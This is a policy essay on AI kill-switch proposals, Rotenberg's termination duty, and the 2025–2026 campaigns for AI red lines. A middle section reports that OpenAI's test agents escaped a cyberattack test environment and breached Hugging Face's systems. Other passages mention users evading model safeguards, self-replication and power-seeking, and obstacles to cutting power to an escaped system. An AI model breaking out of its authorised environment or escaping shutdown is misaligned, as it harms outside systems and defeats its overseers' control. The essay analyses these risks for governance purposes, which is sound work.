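Critics of kill switches worry about who else might use them. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won’t Solve the Rogue AI Problem*, a September 2026 commentary from a technology-policy think tank, argues that a remote shutdown mechanism would attract hackers who want to disrupt an AI provider or its customers. Companies could protect it only imperfectly, and someone might forge a government order. In *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, the lawyers and technologists Bambauer and Nguyen (2026) go further, arguing that a mandatory switch would itself cause disaster.

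The danger is greatest if someone outside the company can operate the switch. The House bill does not require this, since the company would carry out the Secretary's order itself. But a company facing fines of $20 million a day would be under pressure to act quickly on a forged order that looked genuine. Rotenberg's duty does not depend on outside orders, so it avoids this problem. An intruder might still reach the operator's own off switch, but the duty would add little to this risk because companies can already build tools to shut down their own services, as the Center for Data Innovation acknowledges.

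Misuse by the government itself is a stronger objection, and a recent example supports it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's account, relayed in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

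The Center for Data Innovation argues that the episode showed foreign customers that Washington could take away an AI system without warning. That is a real harm, particularly for customers who run critical services on such a system. But the government did this without a kill-switch law, so defeating the House bill would not remove the power. The bill would at least require the Secretary to find that an incident had occurred and to report to Congress. A user getting around safeguards would probably not count as an incident.

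The bill's protections against misuse are weak in other ways. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can then go to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the Pentagon's action against Anthropic in September.

This objection is much weaker against Rotenberg's duty, which does not let an official choose which company to shut down. It still has some force, because any regulator enforcing the duty could threaten a company with penalties over a disputed loss of control. But the regulator would have to show that the company had lost control of its system, and a court could review that claim before the company paid.

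### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The incident that has done most to prompt these debates happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Roll Call, the agents ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models and another that it had not yet released.

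The Center for Data Innovation dates the intrusion to 16 July and notes that OpenAI did not publicly connect it to its own systems until four days later. By then Hugging Face had announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems, so for some days the public knew about the attack but not whose agent was responsible. Hugging Face could defend its own systems but could not switch off OpenAI's models. OpenAI could, but the public dates do not show when its staff realised that they needed to.

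Under the October draft, Rotenberg's duty would have arisen before the escape, but only if OpenAI was going to lose control and could foresee it. Under a literal reading of the final text, the duty may never have arisen, because OpenAI eventually contained the agents, so control was still possible. Neither reading is very useful. If control means the ability to direct and correct a system, the duty arose when the agents left the test environment, because from then on they were acting where nobody at OpenAI had authorised them to act.

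That is the most sensible answer, but it means that OpenAI owed a duty that it may not yet have known about. A fair law would penalise a company only from the time it knew, or should have known, that it had lost control. It would also have to require companies to monitor their agents, or a company could escape the duty by not looking. The guidelines do not explicitly require this, although Kisselburgh and Rotenberg's phrase "maintain control" comes close.

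An earlier shutdown could have stopped the agents from doing anything more, but it would not have repaired the damage they had already done. OpenAI still had to revoke credentials, rebuild compromised infrastructure and strengthen its monitoring, according to the Center for Data Innovation, and the owners of any outside systems the agents had reached had to secure them. This is a good argument against relying on shutdown alone, which Rotenberg does not do, since termination is only one of the twelve guidelines.

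The House bill might not have covered the incident. Its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The Secretary could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that it was still conducting a structured test and that its testers had set the goal of breaking into computers. It is also unclear whether the bill covers an unreleased model, since it applies to companies that make the technology available to others. The bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before the intrusion, so its drafters did not have this case in mind. They should now remove the exclusion for any test that affects outsiders.

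Rotenberg's duty doesn't depend on whether a system has "gone rogue". A company that accidentally releases a dangerous agent has lost control of it, even if the agent formed no plans of its own. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argued that the real lesson of the breach was not that AI had gone rogue, and that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. She has a point, since OpenAI had prompted its models to attack.

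### When the operator does not hold the switch

The strongest objection to the guideline as written is that different incidents need different interventions. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a kill switch can operate at many levels, from blocking a single internet address to disconnecting a whole data centre. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider can cut off that user. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and the people who can carry them out may not work for the company that developed the agent.

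The House bill partly meets this objection. It allows a range of responses and directs the Secretary to consider requiring graduated ones, such as switching to a backup system or an earlier version, and to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Rotenberg's guideline provides only for termination by one institution. A better version would require the operator to take the least disruptive step that reliably restores control, to shut the system down if no such step exists, and to alert whoever else can help. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complained that it remains unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. This version would partly answer those questions for operators, but not for governments.

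A more basic problem is that governments may be unable to stop a system themselves. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied whether American authorities could cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. Officials might not know where the system was running, and backup generators could keep it going. In two recent events, on-site power kept data centres running when their grid connection was severed. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts.

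Probably the best practical argument for putting the duty on operators is that they are usually the first who can act, and often the only ones who can act within minutes. A legal duty would give an operator a strong reason to shut its system down before anyone had to go to court, even though it would not make the courts any faster.

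## How his red lines compare with those of AI safety researchers

Since 2025 the most prominent campaign for AI red lines has come from AI safety researchers, used here to mean people and groups concerned mainly with severe or catastrophic harm from highly capable AI. They want to stop things Rotenberg's lists of bans do not mention, such as models that copy themselves or help someone make a biological weapon. He has signed their main appeal, but he wants red lines for different reasons, which lead to mostly different rules.

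### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They launched it on 22 September 2025, as governments gathered for the UN General Assembly, with the support of more than 200 prominent individuals and 50 organisations. Those totals have since passed 300 and 90. The signatories include Stuart Russell and two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, also signed, and the Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

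The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers define a red line much as Rotenberg does. They give ten examples, from AI control of nuclear weapons to systems that replicate themselves, but endorse no particular line and leave the list to scientists and diplomats. This probably made it easier for company staff and Chinese institutes to sign the same text, but it also means the signatories have not agreed on what to ban.

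*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a civil-society commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that fines and prison sentences can deal with some harms after the fact but are no use against an irreversible loss of human control. It concludes that developers should have to prove in advance that a system will stay within the red lines, just as a nuclear operator must show a very low probability of failure before starting the plant.

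This standard is very demanding. The same commentary asks whether the developers of current language models could provide such proof, and concludes that "probably they cannot". If so, a strict version of the rule would keep most of today's leading models off the market. The commentary accepts this because it holds that the standard should depend on how much protection people need, not on what developers can manage. Anyone who thinks the danger is remote will regard the rule as a moratorium in practice.

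### No agreement by December 2026

The organisers set governments a fairly modest target for 2026. Either the General Assembly would start work on a resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would issue a ministerial statement launching talks on a binding treaty. Governments issued several statements that autumn, but the main ones neither started work on such a resolution nor launched treaty talks.

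The closest was the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones. Leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the call. They asked companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could verify compliance.

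The statement prohibits nothing and is not binding, so a company that ignored it would break no law, although *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) lists it under AI regulation. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and India had not signed by the following day (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, called in its response for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build more capable AI (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*).

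On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). In it, developers promised "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control, including during training". This is close to Rotenberg's termination obligation, but it applies earlier because it covers training and internal use. The promise does not cover copies that outsiders run, and it is voluntary, since the Dutch government classifies the declaration as a diplomatic statement. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reported CeSIA's complaint that the declaration lacked enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

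The UN is working to a later timetable. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation would mean agreeing on common baselines for frontier systems and on ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

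The campaign had also hoped that the UN's new scientific panel would publish a brief on verifiable red lines. The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, both signed the Global Call. Yet they declined to make policy recommendations in their first report because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The UN's next dialogue on AI governance is not until May 2027, and less than four weeks of 2026 remain, so the campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline.

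### Where Rotenberg joins the safety researchers

Rotenberg signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* as an individual. CAIDP is not on the list of signatory organisations.

Rotenberg explained his support in an online lecture for the Vienna university TU Wien in November 2025. In the abstract of *AI and the Global Call for Red Lines* (Rotenberg, 2025), he cites warnings from Russell, Hinton and Bengio that developers cannot fully predict or control some advanced systems. He presents the termination obligation as one of the principles the new campaign builds on, which is fair, since the campaign itself credits the 2018 guidelines.

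Rotenberg goes too far, though, when he writes that frameworks such as the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention turn "these concerns" into concrete prohibitions. The convention names no prohibited use. The AI Act's bans so far address the human-rights part of his argument but not the part he takes from the computer scientists, since none applies to a model merely because its developer cannot control it.

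Rotenberg had tried to stop AI releases long before the campaign began. In March 2023 CAIDP asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial releases of its GPT models, calling GPT-4, then the newest, biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety. That month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

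CAIDP asked an existing agency to apply consumer-protection law to one company's products, while the letter asked every laboratory to stop voluntarily and governments to step in if they refused. Neither request succeeded. The FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI that summer but did not halt any of its products, and OpenAI has kept releasing more capable models.

In their 2024 article, Randolph and Rotenberg wrote that the AI safety institutes set up by the United States and other countries to monitor advanced AI "must be prepared to prohibit the deployment" of unsafe systems. Most safety researchers would agree, but American policy has moved in the opposite direction. Tanner and colleagues describe a June 2026 executive order under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out any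 licensing requirement.

### Rights or catastrophe

Randolph and Rotenberg call the protection of fundamental rights "a good starting point for AI prohibitions". They also write of the "existential risk" of systems that affect people's jobs, housing, credit and education. Safety researchers normally reserve that phrase for human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

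Rotenberg also adapted another AI safety term, "alignment", in a 2024 book chapter that CAIDP lists as "Human Rights Alignment: The Challenge Ahead for AI Lawmakers". In AI safety, alignment usually means getting a system to pursue the goals that people intend. In his title, human rights are the standard and lawmakers are responsible for alignment, whereas a safety researcher would probably have mentioned engineers.

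A legislator can justify a ban based on rights without a forecast, because a city that gives its residents a general-purpose score wrongs them as soon as it does so. A ban based on catastrophe depends on an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is, and experts disagree widely about that. But rights are a weaker basis when nobody has been harmed yet. A model that could help design a pathogen harms no one while it is unused, and by the time its use violates someone's rights, it may be too late to ban it.

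The two camps partly overlap. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Future of Life Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, urged lawmakers to turn limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance into law. He used the language of rights, calling such uses "affronts to our dignity and liberty" (Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026)).

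Still, the bans Rotenberg prioritises, on social scoring and mass surveillance, could easily be left out of an international agreement. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* include both among their examples, but they report that six subjects came up at all their workshops with diplomats and researchers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Neither scoring nor surveillance is among the six. If diplomats start from what everyone already agrees on, they may drop those two bans first.

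### Banning a use or banning a capability

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a commentary on the OECD's site, distinguishes bans on what people do with AI from bans on what an AI system does. In its surveillance example, a ban on use forbids anyone from using a system to track people in public, even if the system is able to. A ban on behaviour requires the developer to build the system so that it never tracks people, even if a user has a legitimate reason to ask or tries to trick it.

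Rotenberg's bans on scoring and surveillance apply to how software is used. They leave the software available for other purposes, and they also cover an institution that builds its own crude system. A ban on certain behaviours by AI systems would do little to prevent scoring, because a welfare office can produce a score with a spreadsheet.

Biological weapons are the opposite case. Making them is already illegal almost everywhere, so forbidding people to use AI to make them would add very little. A requirement that no model give such help would add much more, because it would bind a few developers instead of relying on everyone who might want a weapon to obey. However, a model that refuses everything connected with pathogens is less useful to vaccine researchers. The requirement would also be hard to enforce once a developer has published a model's weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

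### Before training, before release or after control is lost

The 2018 guidelines require that a system be assessed before deployment and terminated after control is lost. Safety researchers often want to act earlier. The escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face supports their view, because a rule that applied only at release would have come too late for a model still in testing.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would forbid companies to deploy advanced AI systems unless the companies took part in a federal testing programme. This requirement is close to what Randolph and Rotenberg wanted from the safety institutes.

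Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could be punished by up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it is very unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

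The ban on superintelligence is a red line in Rotenberg's sense, since no safeguard would make it lawful to cross, but its definition is weak. According to Cappelletti, the bill covers any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. AI already outperforms people at many cognitive tasks, so a court would have to decide how many a system must do better than people before it exceeds human cognitive ability. The term "general-purpose" creates a similar problem in Rotenberg's ban on scoring, but a mistake there would not shut down an industry.

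On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Because the proposed limit would rise whenever developers had adequate safeguards, it is a condition rather than a red line. The proposal also relies on an agreement between companies, which Rotenberg has long thought insufficient.

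| Proposal | What it would restrict | When it applies | Who decides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotenberg's bans | Uses such as social scoring | Before and during use | Legislators, then regulators and courts | Binding only where enacted, as partly in the EU |
| Termination obligation | Running a system that nobody controls | After control is lost | The operator | None |
| September 2026 call | Release without testing | Before release | Companies and outside evaluators | None |
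| Hawley and Blumenthal | Deployment outside a testing programme | Before release | Federal government | Bill |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence, and advanced AI without approval | During development and before deployment | A new federal department | Bill |
| Altman and Brockman | How far AI may exceed human ability | Before each step up | AI companies, by agreement | None |

### New powers for the state

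Rotenberg's original ban on scoring applied only to national governments, and police forces are the most obvious target of his ban on mass surveillance. Sanders and Casar would give the government power over private developers, including the power to refuse approval. Rotenberg doesn't object to such powers in general, since he wants regulators to be able to prohibit unsafe systems. But his work on surveillance suggests that the government that licenses AI may also want to use it against its own citizens, a danger that safety proposals often don't address.

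Some evidence supports this worry. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, according to Tanner and colleagues. A licensing department under the same president could make a stronger threat, because a company can find other customers after losing a government contract but cannot sell at all without a licence. Legislators could reduce the danger by banning the government's own worst uses of AI in the same law that creates the licence.

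The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* propose that an impartial international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, check compliance. It would be less open to pressure from any one government. But it could inspect American and Chinese laboratories only if the two countries let it in, and neither has signed even the non-binding call of September.

### How anyone would detect a breach

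Regulators can enforce a ban on a particular use of AI with ordinary legal tools such as complaints, document requests and lawsuits. These methods are slow, and people who do not know that an institution has scored them will not complain. But investigators know what to look for and do not have to understand how the software works.

A ban on a behaviour requires a test for it, and some behaviours are much easier to test for than others. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* gives self-replication as the easy example, because copying is an identifiable act. Its hard example is "power-seeking", since a system that gathers more computing power may only be doing its job efficiently. Even a good test can prove only that a system will cross a line, not that it never will, because users keep finding new ways around safeguards.

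A limit on general capability avoids some of this difficulty. A week before Altman and Brockman's proposal, Pachocki suggested industry-wide limits based on perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so companies would have a single number to compare. But someone outside the company would have to check that number, and it does not show whether a model would copy itself or help make a weapon. A perplexity limit also would not cover a city's use of a simple program to score its tenants.

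### What each approach would miss

Safety researchers would be right to object that Rotenberg's bans would not stop a dangerous model. A developer could comply with every ban on scoring and surveillance and still release a system that helps an amateur make a pathogen. The 2018 guidelines cover more of this risk because they include a duty to abandon projects with substantial risks. That duty is among the strongest parts of Rotenberg's programme, but he has developed those parts least, and the guidelines leave each institution to judge its own risks.

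The opposite objection is that a focus on future catastrophe leaves present harms unregulated. The September call and the Paris declaration are about frontier models, and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill covers only advanced systems. None of them would have helped the Dutch families whom officials wrongly pursued over childcare benefits, because the software involved was far less advanced. Randolph and Rotenberg quote Kamala Harris, then vice president, on the need to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats against individuals.

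Safety researchers can reply that a legislature can both ban particular uses of AI and regulate the most capable models. The EU has tried to do this in the AI Act, which combines bans with separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. But politicians may not give time to both. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses in the same year that the Commission's president joined the call for control of frontier models. Companies had also lobbied for simpler rules, so concern about catastrophe did not necessarily cause the delay.
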